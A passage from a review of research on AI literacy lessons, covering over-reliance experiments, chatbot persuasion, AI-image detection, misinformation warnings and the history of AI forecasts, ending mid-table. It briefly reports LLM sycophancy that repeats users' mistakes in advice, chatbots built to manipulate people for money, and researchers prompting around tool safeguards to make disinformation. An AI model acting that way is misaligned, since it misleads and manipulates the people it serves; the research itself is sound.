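On these figures, the pupils who read the lesson were more suspicious and also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the lesson had made them more suspicious but left d' at 0.73, they would have accepted about 70% of the right answers and 42% of the wrong ones.

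This is only an illustration from 36 people. Each pupil saw just four answers of each kind, and the apparent fall in discernment could well be due to chance. A proper analysis would also estimate d' and c from each pupil's decisions instead of from group averages.

A general aversion to ChatGPT's answers, caused by the lesson, is a reasonable explanation for at least part of the result. Puppart and Aru doubt this explanation because such an aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. But over-reliance did fall, by 7 points, and the experiment was too small to rule out a much larger fall.

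More suspicion can be useful when many answers are wrong. With discernment (d') held at 0.73, moving from the control group's bias to the lesson group's would have raised the share of correct decisions in this experiment slightly, from 62.5% to 64%. If ChatGPT had been right 90% of the time, the same change would have lowered the share from 77% to 69%. Better discernment helps in both cases, but the right amount of suspicion depends on how often the system is wrong, so a lesson that teaches a fixed amount will suit some systems and not others.

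### A two-hour workshop with practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a longer lesson with pupils aged about 13 to 15 in a French middle school. Their two-hour workshop covered how LLMs produce text, why they make mistakes and why a fluent answer may be wrong. In small groups, pupils also received a task and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it on an LLM and judged the result. If the answer was not good enough, they changed the prompt or asked another question.

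Two days later, these pupils and a control group solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Three of the prompts left out important information, and nobody told the pupils. The problems were on paper, so that pupils could not paste them into the chatbot.

| | Workshop group (76 pupils) | Control group (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
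| Poor prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Good prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Follow-up questions after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for good prompts. The workshop group's judgements of the chatbot's answers also matched the quality of the prompts more closely. The largest effect was that the workshop group asked follow-up questions about twice as often. This may matter more than the results for prompts, because people normally write their own prompts but always have to decide whether an answer is good enough.

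The workshop may also have made pupils better at rewriting prompts. When pupils in the control group replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4 points lower, out of 20, than when they kept it. Workshop pupils had no such drop. The control group rejected only about a fifth of the good prompts, so this comparison rests on few cases, but it shows that rejecting a chatbot's suggestion helps only if the person can replace it with something better.

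Clerc and colleagues ran their own signal detection analysis, using the share of good prompts each pupil accepted (H) and the share of poor prompts they accepted (F) to calculate d', a measure of how well the pupil told the two apart. Average d' was 0.53 in the workshop group and 0.28 in the control group, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.150). Each pupil's score is a very rough estimate because it is based on only three prompts of each kind.

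They also found no difference in response bias, but this result depends on their measure, β, whose logarithm equals d' multiplied by c. β can stay the same if d' rises while c moves towards zero, and the group averages suggest that this happened. The averages imply that c was −0.62 in the control group and −0.35 in the workshop group, so workshop pupils leaned less towards accepting prompts. They also imply that d' was higher in the workshop group, which left the product almost the same in both groups (−0.24 and −0.21). The workshop may therefore have made pupils both more discerning and more suspicious, and the experiment cannot show how large each effect was.

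The evidence has other weaknesses. The researchers could not assign pupils at random, so they assigned whole classes according to the timetable. If the workshop classes were already better at science or had stricter teachers, their pupils might have done better anyway. The statistical tests also treated pupils rather than classes as independent units, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

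Absences could also have biased the comparison. Of the 162 pupils who first took part, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test two days later, and the researchers excluded another 19 who did not finish all six problems. To be counted in the results, workshop pupils had to turn up twice, while control pupils had to turn up only once. If pupils who are often absent also take less care over their work, this difference would make the workshop look more effective than it was.

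The workshop and the test covered different subjects, so pupils applied what they had learned to new material. But the activity was similar, since they had practised judging prompts someone else had written. The results give little evidence about whether pupils would check a chatbot's facts against another source, which Clerc and colleagues neither taught nor measured.

### Machines, tools and companions

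The Estonian and French lessons covered an LLM's mistakes as well as how it works. Chen and colleagues used a video that kept more closely to explaining how LLMs work. It was one of three they made, each under five minutes long, that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. They recruited American adults without a background in computing.

The machine video explained next-word prediction with the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the…", which an LLM might continue with "beach". The narrator did not mention that LLMs make mistakes. The tool video covered uses of LLMs and tips for writing prompts. The companion video described LLMs as social beings that can show empathy.

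In the first experiment, 470 people watched one of the videos or no video, then rated how much LLMs had each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The machine video did not lower the ratings. This is unsurprising for emotional capacities, because people who had not seen the companion video rated them at only 1.62 on average, close to the bottom of the scale. But they rated cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, at 4.47, so those ratings could have fallen a long way.

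People who watched the machine video felt more positive about LLMs than people who saw no video (4.98 versus 4.48 on a seven-point scale), whereas Weizenbaum expected an explanation to make a program less impressive. The viewers were also more confident that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted (5.15 versus 4.70), although the video gave no advice on how to use one.

This does not prove Weizenbaum wrong about ELIZA, whose rules showed how little it could do. Learning that LLMs predict the next word gives people no such reason to think less of LLMs. People who learn this may also believe that LLMs know things and can reason, and those beliefs do not necessarily conflict.

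The videos as a whole made people more confident in their judgments. Viewers reported confidence of 4.95, compared with 4.47 for people who saw no video, although the two groups' average ratings of mental capacities were about the same.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 604 people. Participants answered eight difficult two-choice factual questions using replies from an invented LLM called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that people could scuba dive at a sunken city and then that the authorities had banned all diving there. The researchers varied the two features separately, so half of the contradictory replies gave the right answer.

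The videos made no clear difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which was about 75% of the time in every group. But people who had watched the machine video were more put off by contradictions than the others. They agreed with 57% of the contradictory replies and 87% of the consistent ones, compared with 62% and 85% for all participants together.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes several ways of measuring reliance, such as recording people's first answers and counting how often they switch after seeing the AI's advice. Chen and colleagues instead counted all agreement, including from people who would have given the same answer anyway. With two possible answers, a person who ignored Theta and guessed would agree with it half the time. The 57% agreement rate among people who had watched the machine video may therefore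 mean that they hardly relied on the contradictory replies.

Ignoring these replies was not necessarily more accurate, since half of them were right. In everyday use, however, a contradiction is a good reason to check an answer, and the machine video may have made people more likely to notice one or take it seriously. Chen and colleagues did not test why the video had its effect.

Contradictions were also nearly the only useful clue participants had. The researchers had chosen questions that most people could not answer, and participants agreed with 71% of Theta's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, perhaps because the wrong answers matched what they already believed. These averages give a d' of about −0.29, although the difference in agreement narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers did not test whether the machine video changed people's ability to tell right answers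 from wrong ones, so the experiment shows greater sensitivity to contradictions but not better discernment in general.

### Explanation and practice

The French workshop had better results than the Estonian text, but this doesn't show that practice works and reading does not, because the workshop was also about 30 times as long. The French pupils were younger and could question a live chatbot, while the Estonian pupils had to accept or reject a fixed answer. To isolate the effect of practice, researchers would have to randomly assign people to equally long lessons with and without it, and then give them the same test.

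*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a comparison. The researchers built a 15-minute game in which players take the part of an LLM in training. Players predict the next word, imitate model answers and choose the better of two responses, and the game shows their error going up or down. In December 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to play the game or watch an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Each person then talked with a chatbot that asked for a donation to a children's charity, tried to get money without giving a reason, or recommended a hotel. No real money changed hands.

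People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of complying with the chatbot, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 65%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so this does not mean that 42% fewer people complied. In the control group, 32.4% agreed to pay the chatbot that gave no reason. If the average effect applied to this situation, that share would fall to about 22%.

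The game made people less likely to go along with honest requests as well as the dishonest one. Fan and colleagues accept that it may have built a general resistance to persuasion by AI, but they also see signs of discernment. Players rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the control group did, and those who agreed to pay gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot without a cause. But the payment comparison covers only people who agreed to pay, and the game may have changed which people agreed. Discernment is also hard to measure here because refusing to give to a charity is not a mistake.

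The experiment also does not show that players benefited from taking part in the training process itself. The game included examples of manipulation and explained how LLMs use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade people. A plain text with the same information might have worked just as well. Players rated their own AI literacy higher than the control group rated theirs, but these ratings did not predict who resisted the chatbot.

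Lessons can also improve the answers people get. LLMs tend to go along with what a user has already said, which is called sycophancy. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) found that people who started with poor solutions to a ranking problem received poorer advice from an LLM. After users had a lesson on AI literacy and prompting, the LLM repeated fewer of their mistakes in its advice, but it still repeated some. The French pupils' follow-up questions may have helped in a similar way. In the workshop group, pupils who asked more of them after accepting a poor prompt tended to write better final answers.

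People can probably learn to be selective about what they ask a chatbot without practising. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned Australian adults to see a short animation, a set of images or neither. The 592 people analysed had all used ChatGPT, and none had a university education. The control group rated their likelihood of asking ChatGPT higher-risk health questions at an average of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.69 in the images group and 2.42 in the animation group. The groups did not clearly differ on lower-risk questions.

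General suspicion should have reduced people's willingness to ask both kinds of question, so this result looks more like selectivity than the Estonian one does. But the participants reported only what they intended to do, and might behave differently when ill. Being selective about risk also doesn't make people accurate about it, because avoiding ChatGPT for a serious question is a good decision only if they get better or safer advice elsewhere.

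Practice may matter more for skills that depend on noticing details. For example, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports that short training in spotting visual flaws helped analysts recognise real images, rather than only making them suspicious of everything. However, most wrong chatbot answers have no such visible flaw.

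### Judging answers and judging claims about AI

The French and Estonian experiments tested how people use a chatbot. Misleading narratives are a different problem because they are claims about what AI can do, which people mostly meet in headlines, advertisements and conversation. A pupil who has learned to ask a chatbot follow-up questions and check its answers carefully may still believe a company's claim that its model will replace every doctor within a year, or think that AI will never be any use in medicine.

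A lesson that makes pupils less likely to believe hype could also make them more likely to dismiss later systems that overcome the flaws they were taught about. The Estonian text called ChatGPT "simply an extremely large statistical model" and listed its failures in logic and arithmetic. It might have had either effect, but Puppart and Aru did not ask pupils what they thought AI could do, so their results cannot show whether it did.

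No published trial seems to have taught people how AI works and then tested whether they could tell true claims about its abilities from false ones. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who measured beliefs about whether LLMs have capacities such as intentions or intelligence. Many of these questions have no agreed answer, so the results show which way beliefs changed but not whether they became more accurate.

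Researchers have run large trials of this kind in health education. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* describes ten lessons on judging health claims, tested with 11,344 students in 244 secondary schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. At the end of the term, students took a test of critical thinking about health. The lessons raised the share who passed by about 33 percentage points. This shows that researchers can teach people to judge claims and measure the result on a large scale. It does not show that AI lessons would work as well, since advice on judging evidence about treatments may stay valid for longer than facts about a particular technology.

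A similar test for AI would need both true and false claims, with some of each sounding impressive and others dismissive. For example, it is true and impressive that an AI system, PaperQA2, outscored PhD-level experts on questions about the research literature. The claim that a chatbot can never use information newer than its training data is false and dismissive. Someone who thought AI had no limits would judge both claims correctly, so the test would also need impressive claims that are false. With enough items of each kind, researchers could calculate d' and c separately for impressive and dismissive claims.

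The test would also have to cover subjects that the lesson did not. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, trainees clearly improved on quizzes about the units they had just studied, but their scores on two general AI literacy tests did not rise significantly. The groups were small, with 13 trainees in the first, so the trainees may have made some general progress that the tests did not detect.

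## Warning people about AI-made falsehoods

AI can also mislead people by producing convincing false news and images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* gives an example from December 2025. After a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail halted trains for safety checks, which delayed 32 services.

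One response is to teach people what AI can fake. A forewarning tells them that they may encounter false information. Media-literacy tips add advice on how to spot it, such as checking the source. Psychological inoculation shows people a weak example of a trick and explains it so that they recognise the trick later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. For example, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about common manipulation techniques for *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022).

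All three can also make people doubt true information. People usually believe what they are told unless something makes them suspicious, which is sensible when most of the news they see is true. A warning may make them suspicious of everything, and many people are already too suspicious. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

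### Videos about ChatGPT and Midjourney

Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, tested a forewarning on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One randomly chosen group watched a two-minute video on how to make political disinformation, in which ChatGPT wrote a fake article about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes and the image generator Midjourney made a realistic picture to go with it. Another group saw the same tools produce a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. A control group saw no video. Everyone then looked at eight headlines with pictures, four genuine and four made with AI, and said whether each event had happened.

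People who watched the disinformation video had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake than the control group. Someone who would otherwise have called half the items fake would call about 54% fake. The researchers found no sign that this effect was limited to the false items. Discernment hardly differed, with an average d' of 0.14 after the video and 0.12 in the control group. The published confidence intervals imply that the video could have changed d' by anything from −0.19 to 0.23.

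The evidence for extra suspicion is weaker than it looks, because the 16% comes from an analysis that treated all the ratings as independent, although each person gave eight. When the researchers calculated each person's response bias instead, the differences between the groups could have been due to chance (p = 0.117). The odds of a "fake" answer were 11% higher after the art video, but this could also be due to chance, as could the difference between the two videos. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the warning about politics mattered or whether seeing what the tools could do was enough.

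The disinformation video gave no advice on spotting fakes, so it is not surprising that it failed to improve discernment. Most of its viewers said they felt scared and did not know "what to believe anymore".

The video may also have given people an exaggerated idea of AI. Tulin and colleagues had needed several prompts to get around the tools' safeguards, but they left these out of the video for ethical reasons, which made producing a fake article look easier than it was. They did not ask participants what they thought AI could do, so nobody knows whether the video had this effect.

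### Tips for spotting AI-made images

Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025), in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, gave 1,012 Americans general tips, specific tips or none. The general tips told people to be sceptical, notice how information made them feel and check whether images were authentic. The specific tips told them to look for garbled text, a sharp foreground with a blurry background, and strange details such as extra fingers. Participants then rated 20 real headlines with real photographs and 20 false headlines with AI-made images, from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true).

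| | No tips | General tips | Specific tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief in false headlines with AI-made images | 4.35 | 3.84 | 3.62 |
| Average belief in real headlines | 4.90 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| Difference | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Median discernment (d') | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Median time per headline | 10.3 seconds | 10.5 seconds | 12.3 seconds |

The general tips lowered belief in real and false headlines by about the same amount and did not clearly improve discernment. The specific tips improved discernment but also made people more suspicious overall, lowering belief in false headlines by 0.73 points and in real ones by 0.50. Only half of the AI-made images had any of the flaws that the tips described, which may have limited the benefit.

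*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. One lesson was a paragraph explaining how AI learns to generate images from millions of examples. The others taught people to spot flaws or let them practise. Participants then judged ten AI-made images and five real ones, and about two-thirds judged a new set two weeks later.

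| Lesson | AI-made images recognised | Real images recognised | AI-made images recognised after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 63.5% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 68.1% |
| Tips with example images | 74.3% | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| Game of finding the flaw | 65.7% | 81.4% | 61.5% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| How AI generates images | 64.5% | 84.0% | 64.0% |

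Only the two kinds of tips clearly helped people recognise AI-made images. Explaining how the technology works did not, perhaps because the explanation did not cover what to look for. After two weeks, people who had read tips were still about 5 percentage points ahead of the control group, but differences of this size could be due to chance.

Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their results do not show this. They had decided in advance to ignore any change smaller than 5 points. For the tips with example images, the confidence interval ran from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of 9, so a loss of 5 points or more remains possible.

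Even a small loss in recognition of real images can matter when most images are real. If the averages in the table are exactly right, the tips with examples improve recognition of AI-made images by 13 points and worsen recognition of real ones by 4. In the experiment, where two-thirds of the images were AI-made, that raised overall accuracy from 69% to 76%. If 5% of the images were AI-made, accuracy would fall from 83% to 80%. The tips would reduce total mistakes only if more than about 23% of the images were AI-made. They could still be worthwhile below that level if believing a fake does more harm than doubting a real photograph.

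Longer training with more examples may be better. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, an expert spent 30 minutes showing 32 US intelligence analysts 50 AI-made images and seven real ones. The real ones also had flaws, such as compression marks, so that analysts would not take every flaw as a sign of AI. The analysts judged one set of 40 images before the training and a different set of 40 after it. Half started with one set and half with the other, so researchers can compare trained and untrained analysts on the same images. Untrained analysts got 72% right on one set and trained analysts got 78%. On the other set, untrained analysts got 68% right and trained analysts got 73%.

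The paper reports gains of 9 points overall and 14 points on real images, but these figures do not measure the effect of the training. They come from a part of the statistical model that reflects how much harder one set of images was than the other. The model's full results imply an average gain of about 3 points on real images and 8 on AI-made ones. The paper's signal detection analysis fits these smaller gains. Discernment, measured by d', rose by 0.36, while response bias moved slightly towards calling images AI-made, a change that could be due to chance. The training therefore improved discernment, but it helped less with real photographs than the paper suggests.

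These results may not hold for current images, because the analysts saw images from 2024 generators and newer generators make fewer obvious mistakes. *What you see is not what you get anymore* (2025) notes that AI-made images are increasingly hard to tell from photographs. Old tips could even do harm. Someone who has learned to count fingers may find five on each hand in a new fake and become more confident that it is real.

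Even if people always knew which images were AI-made, they would not know from that alone whether a story was true, because a false story can use a real photograph from another event and a true story can have an AI-made illustration.

### Doubt about true information

Other kinds of warning can also make people doubt true statements. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken et al., 2024) reports a 2022 experiment that tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The researchers used two versions of each, a typical one and one intended to cause less distrust. Participants read two mock Facebook posts, then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones on a four-point scale.

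In the United States, typical news coverage of misinformation lowered ratings of false statements by 0.14 points and of true statements by 0.13. Fact-checks that named the source of a false claim lowered ratings of false statements by 0.35 points and of true ones by 0.11. Only the two kinds of fact-check improved Americans' ability to tell true statements from false ones. The versions designed to cause less distrust generally did no better than the typical ones.

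The paper's summary is too broad in saying that all the interventions reduced belief in false information and harmed the credibility of true information. Typical tips for spotting fake news did not clearly increase scepticism towards true statements in either the United States or Poland. Tips for spotting news bias increased that scepticism in both countries but did not clearly reduce belief in false statements. In Hong Kong, none of the interventions had a clear effect.

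Hoes and colleagues surveyed the Americans again a week later and found that all the effects had disappeared. A single warning may therefore do little lasting good or harm, though people who see warnings every week could still become more distrustful. Reviews of earlier research differ on how long tips work. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News* states that the benefits of tips such as Facebook's appear to last several weeks, while the paper on intelligence analysts states that the benefits of Facebook's tips did not persist.

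### The dispute over inoculation

Over a million people have played *Bad News*, a free online game based on inoculation. Players try to win followers by spreading misinformation. They learn six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, turning groups against each other, impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling. In the first evaluation, players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game than before. But that could mean they had become either more discerning or more suspicious of everything.

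Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the existing data on *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, to separate the two explanations. When the true and false headlines were comparable, players did not get better at telling them apart and just called more of the news false.

Two experiments with *Bad News* did show better discernment, but Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* that neither is convincing. In one, the true headlines had received so much news coverage that players gave them nearly the highest possible ratings before the game. Extra suspicion may have lowered mainly the ratings of the false headlines because players already knew the others were true. In the other, 1,002 people in India rated different headlines before and after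 the game, but everyone saw the two sets in the same order, so the second set may simply have been easier.

Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the order for half of them. They found no clear change in discernment or response bias. Their experiment was large enough to detect an improvement about two-thirds the size of the original, but it could have missed a smaller one.

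Inoculation researchers Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable news without increasing response bias. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis of eight studies.

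The larger analysis is better evidence about inoculation in general, since chance is unlikely to explain a consistent result across so many people. But combining experiments does not remove a flaw that many of them share, such as using true headlines that everyone recognises. An average across games and videos can also hide differences between them, so inoculation might work in general even if *Bad News* does not. Two of the researchers, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, helped to develop the inoculation videos, so they have a stake in the result.

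The two sides also disagree partly because recognising manipulation is different from recognising falsehood. Learning to notice emotional language helps someone judge news only if false stories use more of it than true ones. It can be an unreliable sign, for example when an accurate report of a disaster is very emotional or a false statistic appears in a dull table.

Feedback might help players learn the difference. In an experiment by Leder and colleagues (2024), people who played *Bad News* and then did exercises with feedback became more discerning, but by only 0.06 standard deviations, while people who only played the game showed no clear improvement. Practice with feedback did not help Geissler and colleagues' participants recognise AI-made images.

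### Claims about AI itself

Lessons on misleading claims about AI could have the same side effect as warnings about fake news. Some of the techniques in *Bad News*, such as emotional language and attacks on opponents, also appear in arguments about AI. In either case, spotting them does not show whether a claim is true.

The right amount of suspicion towards claims about AI is harder to work out than for news, which is mostly true. Nobody knows what share of the claims people hear about AI is true, and it probably differs a lot between sources such as research papers and advertisements.

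Researchers who test people on headlines know which ones are false. They can often check claims about today's AI too, but the answers may change. Guo and colleagues told participants that AI often struggles to produce coherent text in images, while noting that some generators could already do it. Anyone who still believes AI often struggles with this is now underestimating it.

A claim about next year's systems often has no known answer yet, and experts may disagree about it. Researchers can still test people's judgement by asking how likely each forecast is and waiting to see what happens. One common measure, the Brier score, takes the difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome (1 if the forecast came true, 0 if it did not), squares it and averages the results. Lower scores are better. Suppose that six out of ten forecasts about AI come true:

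| Person | Probabilities given | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts everything | 10% for every forecast | 0.49 |
| Believes everything | 90% for every forecast | 0.33 |
| Always unsure | 50% for every forecast | 0.25 |
| Discerning | 80% for the six that come true, 30% for the other four | 0.06 |

If only two of the ten came true, the person who doubts everything would score 0.17 and the person who believes everything 0.65. A fair test therefore needs a good mix of true and false forecasts. And by the time researchers can score a forecast about next year, the lesson they were testing may describe systems that people no longer use.

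## Teaching the history of AI

Lessons on the history of AI show pupils that scientists, companies and journalists have announced thinking machines many times since the 1950s. Pupils can check how these earlier forecasts turned out, which they cannot yet do with forecasts about next year's systems. The aim is for pupils to judge the next announcement more carefully.

### Early forecasts and what became of them

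A lesson might begin with the perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed to recognise shapes. It passed signals from light sensors to units with random connections. Experience changed those connections until a particular response stood for, say, a triangle. The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) announced that Rosenblatt had "successfully demonstrated and proven" the concept of a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". The Office was funding the research. At the time, Rosenblatt had only simulated the machine on an IBM computer, and the pilot model was about a year from completion.

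Rosenblatt (1958) was just as bold, writing that the world was "about to witness the birth of such a machine". The *New York Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. So the exaggeration began with the inventor and his funder, not with the press. Once the machine was finished, Rosenblatt pointed out that it could perform only the simplest recognition tasks.

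Herbert Simon, another AI pioneer, made two of the best-known early forecasts. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 30 years after his deadline. He also wrote that machines would be capable, within 20 years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts and read them in context, dates this one to 1960, though people often date it to 1965. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. His view of the job market was therefore more modest than the famous line suggests, but his technical claim was still badly wrong.

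Some famous examples of hype are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, but Minsky denied saying it. The same article described a robot called Shakey as able to travel about the moon for months, when it could barely get along a straight corridor. A teacher who uses the quotation to show that scientists exaggerate may be repeating something a journalist made up.

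The famous forecasts were also bolder than most experts' views. Muehlhauser describes a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Only 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50 years.

The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) shows how disappointment could affect funding. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, for a personal view of AI research. After two months of reading and talking to researchers, he wrote that no part of the field had had the major impact its researchers had promised. He thought one general cause of the disappointment was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows too fast for a computer to search. For example, a chess program that considers 30 moves in every position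 faces 900 lines of play after two moves and 729 million after six.

Respected scientists had written to Lighthill that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He replied that it would be wise to "compare the predictions of the past against performance", which is also the main idea behind a history lesson. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities on the basis of Lighthill's report.

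Lighthill's own judgements had mixed success. He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach", and computers now do it routinely. He also reported that most people who had studied problem-solving programs thought it unrealistic to expect highly general learning systems in the 20th century, and they were right. A lesson that covers only the optimists' mistakes leaves out sceptics' mistakes, such as Lighthill's about handwriting.

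### The expert systems boom and the AI winters

The next boom came in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Some worked well. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called R1 to configure orders for its computers, and by 1986 R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. According to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), companies invested about $1 billion in expert systems in 1985.

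Expert systems gave unreliable answers to questions at the edge of their rules, could not learn, and were expensive for companies to maintain. Many also did only a small part of a professional's work. Doctors, for instance, gained little from diagnostic programs because diagnosis takes up little of their time. Companies came to see expert systems as a failed technology, although developers later used some of the methods in database software.

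*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 panel discussion at which Drew McDermott described a possible "AI Winter", in which companies would lose interest, funding would dry up, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He thought this unlikely, but wanted his colleagues to guard against it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". According to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), a winter began about five years later.

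Roger Schank, another researcher on the panel, did not think public opinion mattered. He expected disappointed business leaders to turn the government against AI. He also admitted to the audience that he had not met his own forecast. Ten years earlier, when a colleague told him he was promising too much, he had answered that he could do it all in ten years.

AI winters depend partly on politics and fashion, but pupils could easily conclude that a winter means the technology has failed. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) reports that the computer scientist James Hendler blamed the 1980s winter partly on cuts in American government funding in the previous decade. He also argued that researchers had "disowned" expert systems while industry was using them successfully. Historians disagree about the dates of the winters. Some say the first began around 1973, while Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes,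 calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

The perceptron shows most clearly why pupils need to know what happened after a disappointment. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not perform some basic operations, such as detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Funding for research on neural networks, the family of systems that includes the perceptron, almost disappeared. The LLMs in today's chatbots are also neural networks, with many more layers and connections. The approach behind the claims of 1958 was good, although the claims themselves were decades too early.

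### Using the past as a starting point

The record of past forecasts is useful because it supplies a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Suppose that two in ten bold forecasts about AI came true. The starting estimate for a new bold forecast would then be a 20% chance of coming true, or odds of 1 to 4.

A pupil then estimates how much more likely the evidence for the new forecast would be if the forecast were right than if it were wrong. If the evidence would be ten times as likely, the pupil multiplies the first number in the odds by ten. The odds become 10 to 4, which is a chance of 10 in 14, or about 71%.

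The same calculation is easier to follow with 100 forecasts, of which 20 will come true and 80 will not. Suppose independent tests show strong early progress for half of the successful forecasts but for only one in 20 of the failures. Then 14 forecasts show strong early progress, and 10 of them will come true.

The table shows how the result depends on both the past record and the new evidence.

| Past forecasts that came true | No useful evidence | Evidence 3 times likelier if the forecast is right | 10 times likelier | 100 times likelier |
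|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 25% | 53% | 92% |
| 2 in 10 | 20% | 43% | 71% | 96% |
| 5 in 10 | 50% | 75% | 91% | 99% |

Two people who disagree about the past can start with probability estimates 40 percentage points apart and still end up close together if the evidence is strong enough. Pupils should therefore use history to form a starting estimate, then revise it based on the evidence. A pupil who answers every new claim with "they said that in 1958" stops at the starting estimate and ignores the new evidence.

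Much of the evidence people hear about AI, including confident company announcements, is weak because it could easily appear even if the system did not work. Impressive demonstrations also accompanied several past failures, including the perceptron. A good result on a new test that outsiders wrote and ran is more useful, because a system that does not work would be unlikely to achieve it.

The hardest part of teaching this history is deciding which past forecasts to count. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that records what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four misses included forecasts that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would write 90% of code.

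This 20% success rate happens to match the invented example, but it would be a poor base rate for AI forecasts in general. Bold predictions attract attention because they are extreme, which probably also makes them fail more often than cautious ones. With only five forecasts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%, even if they were a random sample of bold forecasts.

Counting only hits and misses also hides how late a forecast was. Simon's chess forecast, which took 40 years to come true instead of ten, counts as a miss, and so does a forecast that comes true six months late. Someone choosing a career needs to know whether a change that did not come this year is likely to come next year or in the 2060s.

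Pupils also need a base rate for forecasts that AI will not do something. They could collect claims that a task was beyond computers, such as Lighthill's about handwriting, and count how many turned out to be wrong. Otherwise, a history lesson gives them a reason to doubt hype but not dismissals of AI.

### The recent record

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress, unlike the famous early ones, which overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

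| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
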